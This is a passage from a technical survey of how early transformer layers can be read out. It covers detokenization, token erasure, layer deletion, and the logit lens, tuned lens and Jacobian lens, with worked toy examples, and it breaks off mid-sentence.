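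In a newer study, *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) covered many more models and located the process more precisely. They paired split words that Llama-2-7B joins successfully with ones it fails to join. For example, the model turns "po" and "or" into something close to its usual representation of "poor", but does badly with "err" and "or". With activation patching, they copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the late-layer state moved towards "poor". Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention thus passes on a signal from the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the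 last.

Words split into more pieces take more layers. Information that closes 80% of the gap is in place by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. The pieces in between relay the signal, each over two or three layers, and the signal reaches each piece about one layer after the previous one. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. Models with rotary position encoding, such as the Llama family, needed 1 to 5 layers, while models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10.

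When a model fails to join the pieces of a word, its final output can look much like a bad early readout. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" hardly changes what Llama-2-7B predicts next, but after "advance" and "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats "d" as the start of a new word. Some odd words in early readouts could likewise be reasonable continuations of a fragment that the model has not yet joined to the rest of its word.

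Neither study gives clear evidence about rare names and technical terms, where joining tokens matters most. Busigin and Pinter's method compares each word with a single-token version of it, which these words don't have. Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test covers them, but when the model fails to repeat a word, the cause could be the prompt or the hidden state.

### Token erasure

While the first layers build the whole word, its individual tokens become harder to detect. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes (separate linear predictors) at every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to predict the current token, the next one or one of the three before it. At the last tokens of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers.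 The same happened at the last tokens of words split into several tokens, but not at other tokens.

Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. An early readout at these positions may therefore recover neither the input token, which the state no longer resembles, nor the next token, which it does not yet resemble. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the state could still hold it in a form the probe can't extract.

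The interpretation also fits Llama-2-7B better than Llama-3-8B. When the researchers used erasure to pick out likely units of meaning from Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered with Llama-2-7B were either names or words split into several tokens, compared with 5% for Llama-3-8B. Many of Llama-3-8B's other sequences were longer phrases such as "gold medalists", possibly because its vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words are split.

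### Four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, fitted detokenization into an account of the whole network. They proposed that language models pass through four overlapping stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins the output |
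| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text that may be useful later | Probes improve, but the logit lens hardly approaches the final output |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

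On this account, a next-token prediction begins to form only around the middle of the network. Attention patterns support the account's description of the first stage. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models that Lad and colleagues examined, early layers put much more of their attention on the five preceding tokens than later layers do.

The evidence for the second stage is weaker. The finding that the model makes little progress towards a prediction there comes from the logit lens, which would also show little progress if it misread early layers. The count of token-promoting neurons has a related problem. Lad and colleagues identified these neurons by multiplying their output weights by the final unembedding, so the count would miss an early neuron that promotes a word in its own layer's coordinates. Their account may still be right, but neither measure can distinguish an absent prediction from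 one that the unembedding can't decode.

### What happens when a layer is missing

Lad and colleagues developed their account of the stages starting from two experiments that don't use a lens. They deleted one layer at a time, so that the hidden state skipped it unchanged, and separately swapped neighbouring layers. They measured the effect on the final output over a million tokens of text. In most cases the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. The first layer was the exception, as it had been for Belrose and colleagues. Deleting or swapping it spread the output probability nearly evenly across tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. They conclude that the first layer is more "an extension of the embedding" than a normal layer, which agrees with the special role of the first MLP in GPT-2 Small.

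The pattern recurs in a recent model that takes sound as input. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni on questions about 40 audio clips, bypassing each of the 48 layers in its language part one at a time. Bypassing layer 0, where the encoded sound enters, lowered accuracy by 65 points, or 26 of the 40 clips. Bypassing any one interior layer lowered it by at most 10 points, or four clips, and individual answers vary somewhat between runs. Fan and colleagues also tracked the effects of each deletion on a clip about the Kennedy assassination. Without layer 0 or layer 1, the word "assassination" no longer appeared in the readouts at the audio positions. Without the last layer, the model failed to give a valid answer. The answer still appeared inside the network whichever single layer was removed. Because these effects were tracked on only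 one clip, they illustrate a possible division of labour between layers more than they establish one.

Deleting a layer removes its update and leaves the rest of the hidden state in place. The damage from deleting layer 0 therefore shows that later layers depend on its update, but not whether the update contains anything important about the answer. The model can do nothing without the embedding, for example, yet the embedding contains at most a guess based on the current token. Conversely, the hidden state may contain a clear prediction near the end of the network, but deleting one of those layers can do little damage because the other updates already carry the answer.

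Damage from losing the first layer therefore fits either view. The layer may identify the current token, as the no-prediction view holds, or it may put information into the coordinates that every later layer uses, as the misreading view holds. A deletion is more informative when the researcher measures a specific result. When Busigin and Pinter removed the MLP output of layer 1 in Llama-2-7B, the cosine similarity between the late-layer states of split words and those of the same words left whole fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the MLP output of layer 0 did similar damage, but removals after layer 3 had a negligible effect. At least part of the damage from deletion in those first layers is therefore to the process that joins the pieces of a split word.

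Most deletions have only a mild effect, which also counts against a strict version of the stages. If every layer in the second stage carried out a step that the next layer required, removing a layer or changing the order should do much more harm.

### The flat first phase in multilingual models

Some of the most cited evidence for an empty early phase comes from a study of whether multilingual models work internally in English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts with one obvious next token, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. At each layer of Llama-2, they recorded the logit-lens probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English equivalent, "flower". In the translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers at any of the three model sizes.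 The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it in the last layers.

In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the readout's entropy was about 14 bits through layer 40. The maximum for its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits, so the distribution was nearly uniform. Wendler and colleagues explain that the first phase builds a better representation of the current token and is "not yet directly concerned with predicting the next token". They add that the hidden states in this phase are largely orthogonal to the output tokens, which makes every logit small.

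Their own measurements don't fully support the point about orthogonality. They computed what they call token energy, the average squared cosine between a hidden state and the rows of the unembedding, divided by the same average among the rows themselves. Its square root stayed near 20% from the first layers until layer 70, but the readout became sharp around layer 41, where entropy fell to 1 or 2 bits. If low token energy made the early readouts flat, those between layers 41 and 70 should be flat too. The readout must sharpen at layer 41 because of a change in which tokens the small readable part of the state favours.

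Researchers have since found a similar order in other models, and *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* describes three general phases as the main current theory. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated the measurement with Llama-2-7B and two more multilingual models, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B. In all three, the probability of the right word in any language was low in early layers and became most visible in later ones. *OpenSeal* (2026) follows two 7-billion-parameter models through training on a Chinese fill-in task. The readout leans weakly and unsteadily towards English at layer 20, is clearly dominated by English at layer 24, and moves towards Chinese in deeper layers.

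All these curves come from the final unembedding, so the misreading view could explain the flat part of each. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds a check that doesn't depend on the unembedding. For prompts that go from English to Russian, the logit lens gives Cyrillic tokens a combined probability of only 5% to 10% through layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. Activation patching on the same prompts, which measures changes in the model's output, mostly finds the same starting layers, so the choice of script probably does form late in this case. But the two methods were compared only on the script and language of the next word, and its meaning could form at different layers.

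Two exceptions show readable languages much earlier. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that in BLOOM-7.1B, prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese give the target language a probability of 0.4 to 1 up to layer 10. This could be an echo of the input, because the prompt and the expected answer are in the same language and the logit lens often returns the input token in smaller BLOOM models. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compares models that reason in different languages. In CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, the top tokens are mostly Japanese from the early layers on, while Qwen-3 and Swallow show many Chinese tokens. So not every model has a first phase with no language signal. But a Japanese token may be a poor continuation of the text, and *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* judges the tokens' language by inspection, without scoring them as predictions.

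### Information without a prediction

The main problem with this view is that a state can contain a lot of information without containing a next word. Kaplan and colleagues identified the current word from early and middle layers by comparing the state with the input embeddings. Busigin and Pinter could tell from layer 2 of Llama-2-7B whether the model would succeed in joining a split word. Their probe averages the states for successes and for failures separately, then scores a new state by its position along the line between the two averages. Given one success and one failure in ordinary sentences, it ranks them correctly 97% of the time.

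That information matters for the output. For the fifth of split words that the model joined best, its top next-token prediction matched the one it gives after the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst fifth. So a layer 2 state can help forecast how good the final prediction will be, even if it doesn't contain the predicted word.

Bayazit and colleagues also classified hidden states by language without using the unembedding. For each layer, they fitted a statistical model with one cluster per language and identified the cluster that a new state most resembled. In OLMo-2, one language dominated the result at nearly every layer, whereas the estimates from decoded text generally changed much later. The clusters come from texts in each language, so they mainly capture the language of the input. This result is consistent with early layers representing the input. The researchers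 acknowledge that neither method can be checked against a known right answer.

In the audio model, early states also strongly affected the answer. Fan and colleagues took ten clips that the model answered correctly with the sound and incorrectly without it. They copied the hidden states at the audio positions from the run with sound into the run without. Copying the early band of layers restored all ten correct answers, and copying the last band restored none. Yet the readout of that early band gave the right option 41% of the time with real sound and 38% with silence, a difference well within chance. They took the band boundaries from research that applied the Jacobian lens, a corrected readout, to text models. Roughly the first third of the layers in those models also gave empty readouts through the lens.

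The ten restored answers show that the early states contain the information about the sound that the model needs, in a form that the unembedding barely decodes. They don't show that the early layers had already computed the answer, because copying early states at every audio position is nearly the same as giving the model the recording again. The remaining layers can then compute the answer as usual.

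The claim that early layers contain no prediction is too strong. The linear shortcuts of Yom Din and colleagues often recovered the final top token from early layers of the largest GPT-2. The claim is most accurate when the next word depends on distant context or on a fact the model has not yet retrieved, and least accurate when the last word or two nearly determine the next one.

This view also does not explain why one wrong token appears rather than another. That depends on how the unembedding responds to a state it was never fitted to, so even a layer that holds no prediction can be misread.

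## The view that early layers hold rough guesses based on word frequency

Some words are likely almost anywhere in English text, so even a hidden state with very little information about the context could support a crude prediction. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, October 2025, revised March 2026) applies this idea to early layers in an account called "Guess-then-Refine". It argues that very common tokens rank at the top in the first layers because the model has not yet gathered enough context to do better, and that later layers replace them with tokens that fit the text. If so, a good decoder should find mostly common tokens in early layers and rarer ones in later layers.

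### Common tokens in the first layers

Gupta and colleagues cut paragraphs from English Wikipedia at random points between words and had GPT2-XL (the 48-layer GPT-2), Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B predict the next token. Typical prefixes were a sentence or two long, and the shortest had two words, such as "Several different". At every layer, the researchers decoded the hidden state with the tuned lens and recorded the top token.

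They sorted these top tokens into four groups by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up 23% to 25% of the text, depending on the model's vocabulary. The next 90 make up 16% to 20%, the next 900 make up 16% to 21%, and the remaining tens of thousands make up 35% to 40%.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first for more than 75% of the prefixes, compared with about 33% in the model's final output. In Llama3-8B, the shares were about 57% and 30%, and the other two models showed a similar trend. Tokens from outside the top 1,000 ranked first for only about 10% of prefixes in the early layers, but that share was several times larger by the last layer.

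Later layers replace most of the tokens that rank first in early layers. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when one of the ten most common tokens ranked first after layer 1, a different token ranked first after the final layer about 80% of the time. When the first-layer token was outside the 1,000 most common, this happened almost 100% of the time.

A fifth of the common-token choices survive to the final layer, which suggests that the early readouts reflect more than overall frequency. A lens that returned "the" for every text would agree with the model only as often as the model predicts "the", and "the" makes up only 4% to 5% of the corpus. The early state probably already identifies the current word, which helps considerably in predicting the next one. For example, "the" is much more likely after "of" than it is in general.

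Gupta and colleagues also traced each model's final choice back through the layers. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the final choice was a determiner such as "the" or "a", it first reached the top of the readout around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. The researchers acknowledge that token frequency alone could explain this difference. A lens that always ranked "the" first would be right from the first layer whenever the model's final choice was "the".

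They therefore tested factual answers, which contain fewer common words. When Pythia-6.9B gave a correct three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones narrow the options, as when "City" follows "New York". Word frequency is a less likely explanation for these results, but layer 12 of 32 is well beyond the first layers.

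### The same states through the logit lens

The plain logit lens gives nearly the opposite result. When Gupta and colleagues applied it to the early states, the most common tokens were a minority of the top choices, and tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominated. They attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early layers, and point out that this group of rare tokens is by far the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a ranking unrelated to the text would put a token from this group first about 98% of the time.

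So the common tokens dominate only after the trained translator corrects the early state. The early state may already hold this guess, or the translator may add it.

### How averaging can produce the guess

When several contexts produce hidden states that the tuned lens can't distinguish, it minimizes its KL loss by returning the average of their final distributions $p$, as in the toy case of the two capitals:

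$$q^*(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(v) \mid h_\ell\right]$$

When the contexts share a common word as their second choice, the average can rank first a token that none of them ranks first.

Suppose a model reads four texts, which end in "the kingdom of", "a molecule of", "a game of" and "the music of". Its final output gives "the" a probability of 0.3 each time, and gives the other 0.7 to "Portugal", "oxygen", "chess" and "Mozart" respectively. If an early state identifies only the current word, "of", the lens gives the average of these four distributions for every text. That average gives "the" 0.3 and each of the four rarer words 0.7/4, or 0.175. The lens therefore ranks "the" first for all four texts, although the model's final output never does.

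This is the best output available to the lens, with a divergence of 1.4 bits per text. Lowering "the" to 0.1 and dividing the rest equally would raise the divergence to 1.62 bits. Giving the whole 0.7 to "Portugal" would reduce the divergence to zero on the first text but make it infinite on the other three.

In this example, a common word ranks first in every early readout but in no final one, so the later layers appear to replace every early guess. Both main findings of *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* would appear in an extreme form, even though the early state contains only the word "of". The guesses could therefore come from the lens.

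The objection also weakens Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that falling back on corpus statistics "naturally emerges" from the pressures of pre-training. Pre-training scores only the last layer's output, so it does not directly reward early states for giving sensible probabilities when decoded. The tuned lens is trained separately at each layer to produce such probabilities from that layer's state.

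### Checks on the trained lens

Gupta and colleagues ran several checks on whether the tuned lens favours common tokens. In one, they averaged each token's probability over many prefixes at four intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B, and compared these averages with those from the final layer. The tuned lens averages matched the final layer's, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers.

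This check covers early layers and rules out a lens that inflates the probability of common tokens. It can't rule out averaging, which would produce the same match. In the four-text example, "the" has an average probability of 0.3 in both the lens and the model, and each rarer word has 0.175 in both. The common word ranks first in the lens because the remaining probability is split among the rarer words.

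They also argue that a bias in the KL loss should affect every layer, because the translators for all layers train on the same loss, yet common tokens dominate only in early layers. This is a good reply to the worry that KL training always favours common tokens, but averaging over contexts should matter most in early layers. As the state comes to distinguish "kingdom of" from "molecule of", the lens averages over fewer contexts, and the common word no longer ranks first.

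Gupta and colleagues ran a more direct test by training a new tuned lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, so that the lens would learn about it roughly as often as about a token ranked between 101 and 1,000. In early layers, "the" was the second most frequent top token with the original lens. It was still second with the new one, far ahead of tokens from the 101–1,000 group. The researchers conclude that the early states themselves contain information that favours common tokens.

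How much this shows depends on how the masking worked, and their description fits two procedures. They may have multiplied the loss term for "the" by 1/1,000 in every text. In the four-text example, the best output would then give "the" about 0.04% and each rarer word about 25%, so if averaging were the only cause, "the" would drop from the top. The fact that it stayed there would then support the view that the hidden state holds a guess. Another possible reason is that the translator can change only the hidden state, not the unembedding, so lowering "the" might also lower words with similar unembedding rows.

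Alternatively, they may have skipped most of the positions where "the" was the model's top prediction. In the example, "the" is never the top prediction, so the lens would still give it 0.3. Either way, the test reduced the weight of only one of the ten most common tokens. Reducing all ten at once would be more informative.

Two further experiments in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* test whether tuned-lens readouts track the model's processing, but they provide little evidence about the first layers. One patches activations between MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and SST, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. The researchers used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D for MMLU, fill the top ranks. They compared this layer with the point where patching indicated that the model switches from collecting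 the options to choosing among them. The two agreed for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B.

They did not agree for Llama3-8B. In one sentiment example, the readouts are mostly line breaks from layer 7 to layer 14, and "positive" becomes the top token only at layer 19. "Neutral", which is not a permitted answer, is among the top tokens at around the same depth, so the switch appears later in the lens readouts. Even where the test succeeded, it supports the lens only in the middle of the network, on tasks with a few fixed answers, and doesn't show why "the" is the top token after layer 1.

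The other experiment imitates early exit by checking how often an intermediate layer's top token matches the final one. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely when the final token was a function word or punctuation as when it was a noun, verb or adjective. These runs include early layers but decode them with the same tuned lens. A lens that returned common words by averaging would also match more often on common words, so the result can't show where the guess comes from.

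Evidence from outside the lens supports a related claim, that easy predictions settle in earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues found the layer after which the tuned lens's top answer stopped changing in Pythia 12B, and compared it with how late in training the model's answer to the same question became fixed. The two correlated positively on all 11 tasks with a reported result, with rank correlations from 0.156 to 0.660. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight of them. The order in which the tuned lens's readouts settle therefore reflects something about the model, but this measure concerns when the final answer appears, not what precedes it in the first few layers.

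### Do the lens and the model use the same features?

A lens could predict the final output from features that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues devised two causal tests for this. The first, causal basis extraction, looks for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens. For a direction $v$, they define its influence on a function $f$ as

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\right]$$

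where $r(h, v)$ is the hidden state with the information along $v$ erased. The method finds the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then erase each direction from the model's own hidden states and measure how much the final output changes.

They erase a direction by setting the state's value along it to its average over many texts, rather than to zero, because the model may rely on that average as a constant.

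Belrose and colleagues measured each direction's influence on the lens and on the model at every layer of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, but the result they discuss is from layer 18. There, the two influences had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

A high correlation in the first layers would still be compatible with averaging. In the four-text example, both the lens and the model use the direction that identifies "of". Erasing that direction changes both outputs, so the lens scores well even though it returned "the", which the model never ranked first.

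The second test, stimulus-response alignment, checks whether the two outputs change in the same way. If an edit to the hidden state doubles the lens's probability for "dog", the model's probability for "dog" should also rise. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the state's values along them with values from another, randomly chosen text. They then computed

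$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\langle S, R\rangle_w}{\|S\|_w\,\|R\|_w}$$

where $S$ is the resulting change in the lens's log probabilities and $R$ is the change in the model's. The weights $w$ reduce the effect of tokens that the model considers unlikely. An alignment of 1 means that the two outputs move in exactly the same direction.

Alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, so training the lens improved agreement with the model, even in early layers. But alignment was lower in earlier layers than in later ones, and the dispute about frequency guesses concerns the early layers.

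Both tests also miss the effect of the translator's constant, $b_\ell$, which could largely explain the preference for common words. Editing the hidden state doesn't change $b_\ell$, so most of the constant's effect cancels when the researchers compare the lens's output before and after the edit.

### A lens that keeps the later MLPs

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) restates the underlying worry as the risk that a trained lens relies on features of the early state that merely predict what later attention layers will bring in from other positions. It proposes the Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens, which replaces the output of every later attention layer at the last token position with a learned constant and lets the model's own MLPs run as usual. No new information can then reach that position, and the model's own components do most of the conversion from the early state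 to the final one.

The OCA lens also has far fewer parameters, at most about 77,000 in GPT2-XL, compared with 2.56 million for the matrix in one tuned-lens translator. It therefore has less capacity to learn predictions of its own. It still came closer to the model's final output. By around layer 35 of GPT2-XL, its loss was below 0.01, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer. The OCA lens also scored better than the tuned lens at all layers on versions of both causal tests, and the result held for several other ways of editing the hidden state.

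So the tuned lens is not the most faithful decoder available, at least for GPT-2. The comparison doesn't show whether early layers favor common words, because *Optimal ablation for interpretability* does not sort early predictions by word frequency. The OCA lens also learns its constants by matching the final output, so it could learn to return an average prediction when the state contains little information. If it still ranked common words first in the earliest layers, the result would at least not depend on a freely trained matrix.

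Its results also raise the question of whether later layers always "refine" the prediction. On prompts that include examples with wrong labels, an intermediate readout can be more accurate than the model's answer. When GPT2-XL classified Wikipedia articles by topic after such examples, the best layer's readout beat the final output by 19.2 percentage points with the tuned lens and by 28.8 with the OCA lens. Some later changes must therefore make the prediction worse, and the 80% replacement rate doesn't distinguish them from improvements.

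A more accurate readout can also be a poorer guide to how a state affects the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tried to choose the best layer of Gemma-2-2B for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to push the model towards a particular answer. The tuned lens improved the readout of geography facts at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698, but it was a good guide to the best steering layer only for geography. The paper argues that the plain logit lens measures "exactly what the steering mechanism uses".

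### How far the dispute is settled

The observation itself is sound. With a tuned lens, common tokens dominate the readouts from the first layers of four models from three families. This is not because the lens gives those tokens too much probability overall. The readouts are also a reasonable estimate of what an observer could predict from an early state, given the statistics of the model's outputs.

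The evidence is much weaker for the further claim that the model itself makes a frequency-based guess in those layers and then revises it. Barez and colleagues warn that learned maps can hide intermediate steps by producing predictions that resemble the final output. In the first layers, these predictions may resemble the average of many final outputs. Of the checks so far, only the retraining experiment might show whether the guess is in the model's hidden state or is produced by the lens, and it tests one word in one model.

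The model also may not need to store such a guess early. A word's overall frequency is the same for every text, so later layers can add it as a constant. The logit lens, which leaves out everything later layers add, does not show common words in the first layers. This is consistent with later layers adding the preference for common words, but also with early layers holding a guess in coordinates that the unembedding can't decode.

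An intervention could test whether the guess is in the early state or comes from the tuned lens. A researcher would edit first-layer states so that the lens gives "the" less probability while its other predictions stay roughly the same, then run the remaining layers. If the model's own probability for "the" fell across many texts, later layers would be using a guess that the early state contains. If it hardly changed, the guess would come from the lens. The stimulus-response test of Belrose and colleagues is similar, but it averages over all tokens and edits the ten most influential directions together, so it can't isolate the effect on common words.

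## Whether a corrected readout makes early layers legible

Because a tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it is hard to tell whether a sensible early readout comes from the hidden state or from the lens. A correction fitted without that output is a cleaner test. If early layers hold readable content in different coordinates from the final layer, such a correction should reveal it. If the readouts stay noisy, either the content isn't there or the correction is wrong for those layers.

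The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is one such correction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and used it mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including intermediate results it never writes down, rather than to predict the next token, and this affects what the early readouts can show.

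### From a small change to a list of tokens

The method starts from the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to this state changes the final state at the same position and, through attention, the final states at later positions. When $\delta$ is small, the change at position $t'$ is close to a matrix times $\delta$:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

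This matrix is the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final state changes with one coordinate of the early state. Backpropagation, which computes gradients in training, also gives these rates without changing each coordinate separately.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect on the output with its particular use in that prompt. To isolate the general effect, Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, over every starting position, and over the present and all later positions:

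$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer. The lens multiplies a hidden state by that matrix, then applies the usual last steps:

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}_f(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

For Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the state before the last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added odd tokens to the readouts. With as few as ten passages, their lens did better than the other lenses on their main tests, and more text helped only modestly.

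The J-lens can correct a change of coordinates but not a constant added by later layers, because it lacks the constant term in Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens. In the toy model where later layers add (0, -2) to every state, a small change to the early state produces an equal change in the final one. The Jacobian $J_\ell$ is therefore the identity matrix, which makes the J-lens identical to the logit lens, and it gives "]]" a probability of 98%. Where the later layers swap the two coordinates, the Jacobian is that swap, and the J-lens recovers "Paris" at 87%.

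### Why training on the output can bring in later conclusions

Suppose that one coordinate of an early state, $s$, is 1 in French texts and -1 in Italian texts. The final state has a coordinate $f$ that favours Paris over Rome, and

$$f = 0.1\,s + g$$

where $g$ is what attention later brings from another position that names the country: 1 for France and -1 for Italy. If 90% of the French texts name France and 90% of the Italian texts name Italy, $g$ averages 0.8 in French texts and -0.8 in Italian ones. A regression of $f$ on $s$ therefore has a slope of 0.9. The Jacobian is only 0.1, because changing $s$ at this position leaves the country's name at the other position as it was.

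The regression predicts the answer better, but its readout of the early state includes information that the model has not yet retrieved, as a tuned lens's readout can. The Jacobian measures only how the early state itself affects the final state.

In Sonnet 4.5, the two corrections differ in this way. On a prompt that leads through Mars to its colour, red, the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers go up. The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.)

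They repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known intermediate word that is in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, though only modestly higher than the logit lens on two. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost nothing on two sets. On the two-step questions, erasing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word from the hidden state changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the other lenses' directions.

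The ranking is nearly reversed for next-token prediction. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and through most of the network the J-lens diverges from the model's output more than the uncorrected logit lens does. So if the J-lens predicts the next token poorly, that is only weak evidence that the state contains no prediction of it.

### The first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The J-lens improves most on the logit lens between about layers 38 and 58, where it often gives relevant concepts and the logit lens mostly doesn't. In roughly the first third of the model, both lenses give about equally noisy readouts. Gurnee and colleagues measured the change in several ways at 25 evenly spaced layers. They caution that this sampling makes the change look sharper than it is, and that it is more gradual in some other models.

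One measure is next-token accuracy, the share of positions where the J-lens's top few tokens include the model's final top-ranked token. It is near zero through most of the early layers, starts to rise slowly near layer 38, and jumps in the last few layers. Because the J-lens predicts the next token poorly even in the middle layers, low accuracy in the early layers is little evidence on its own about whether they are legible.

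Excess kurtosis is more informative, because it doesn't require the readout to predict anything. For the logits $z$ of one readout, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(z-\bar z)^4\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(z-\bar z)^2\right]\right)^2} - 3$$

where $\bar z$ is their mean. The value is zero when the logits follow a bell curve and rises when a few of them stand far above the rest. Take 100,000 tokens whose logits follow a bell curve, and raise ten of them to 15 standard deviations above the mean. Excess kurtosis goes from zero to about 4.7. In Sonnet 4.5, it stays near zero through the first third of the layers, so no group of tokens stands out from the rest. Yet the highest of 100,000 values on a bell curve is still more than four standard deviations above the mean, so widely spread logits can still produce a hallucinated readout.

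Occupancy measures how many J-lens vectors it takes to describe a hidden state. Each vocabulary token has one J-lens vector, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. An algorithm approximates the state as a sum of these vectors with positive weights, adding one vector at a time. Occupancy is the number of vectors added before the next one would improve the approximation less than a random direction would. It is near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle layers. Even in the middle layers, the chosen vectors account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states beyond what random directions explain.

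Gurnee and colleagues compared layers using centered kernel alignment. For each layer, the method measures how similar every token's J-lens vector is to every other token's, then checks how closely these similarities match between two layers. Two layers can score high even if they use different coordinates, as long as they arrange the tokens in the same pattern. The first third of the layers form a block with high similarity to each other and low similarity to later layers, followed by a long middle block and a short final one.

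They also checked whether the same top token recurs at nearby positions more often than chance. In early layers it barely does. Random noise would produce this result, but so would an accurate readout of the current word, because that word changes from one position to the next.

These measures all depend on the lens through $J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in early layers, the J-lens vectors of the whole vocabulary lie in a small part of the available space, and that near layer 38 they spread out to cover most of it. A lens whose vectors share a few dimensions barely responds to anything in the other dimensions, so the early-layer lens could produce low kurtosis and low occupancy even when the state is rich in content.

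The tuned lens doesn't make these layers any clearer. Between layers 0 and 33, its matrix is close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from the constant it adds. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that its readout there doesn't depend on the input. The measurement is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. In the toy model with the missing constant, the two readouts also differed only by a fixed correction, yet the corrected readout still depended on the input, because the state already favoured Paris over Rome. Comparing the tuned lens's early readouts across different texts would show whether they vary. If they barely do, the constant may also explain the common words in other models' early tuned-lens readouts.

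Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the noisy readouts in the first third of the layers. The J-lens may break down there and miss content that is present, or the early states may contain nothing that is linearly accessible, influences the output and could be put into words by the model. They don't choose between these explanations, and note that the separate early block fits both. They call the "J-space" empty in these layers, but the J-space consists of whatever a few J-lens vectors can build, so whether it is empty also depends on the lens.

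### A blend of two countries

To check whether layer 38 matters to the model and not just to the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave it ambiguous inputs. In a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input embedding of a country's name with a blend of two:

$$e_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. For each combination, they moved $\alpha$ from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A) and recorded the hidden state at that position in every layer.

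Their main measure uses no lens. It locates the blended state along the line between the two pure states at the same layer:

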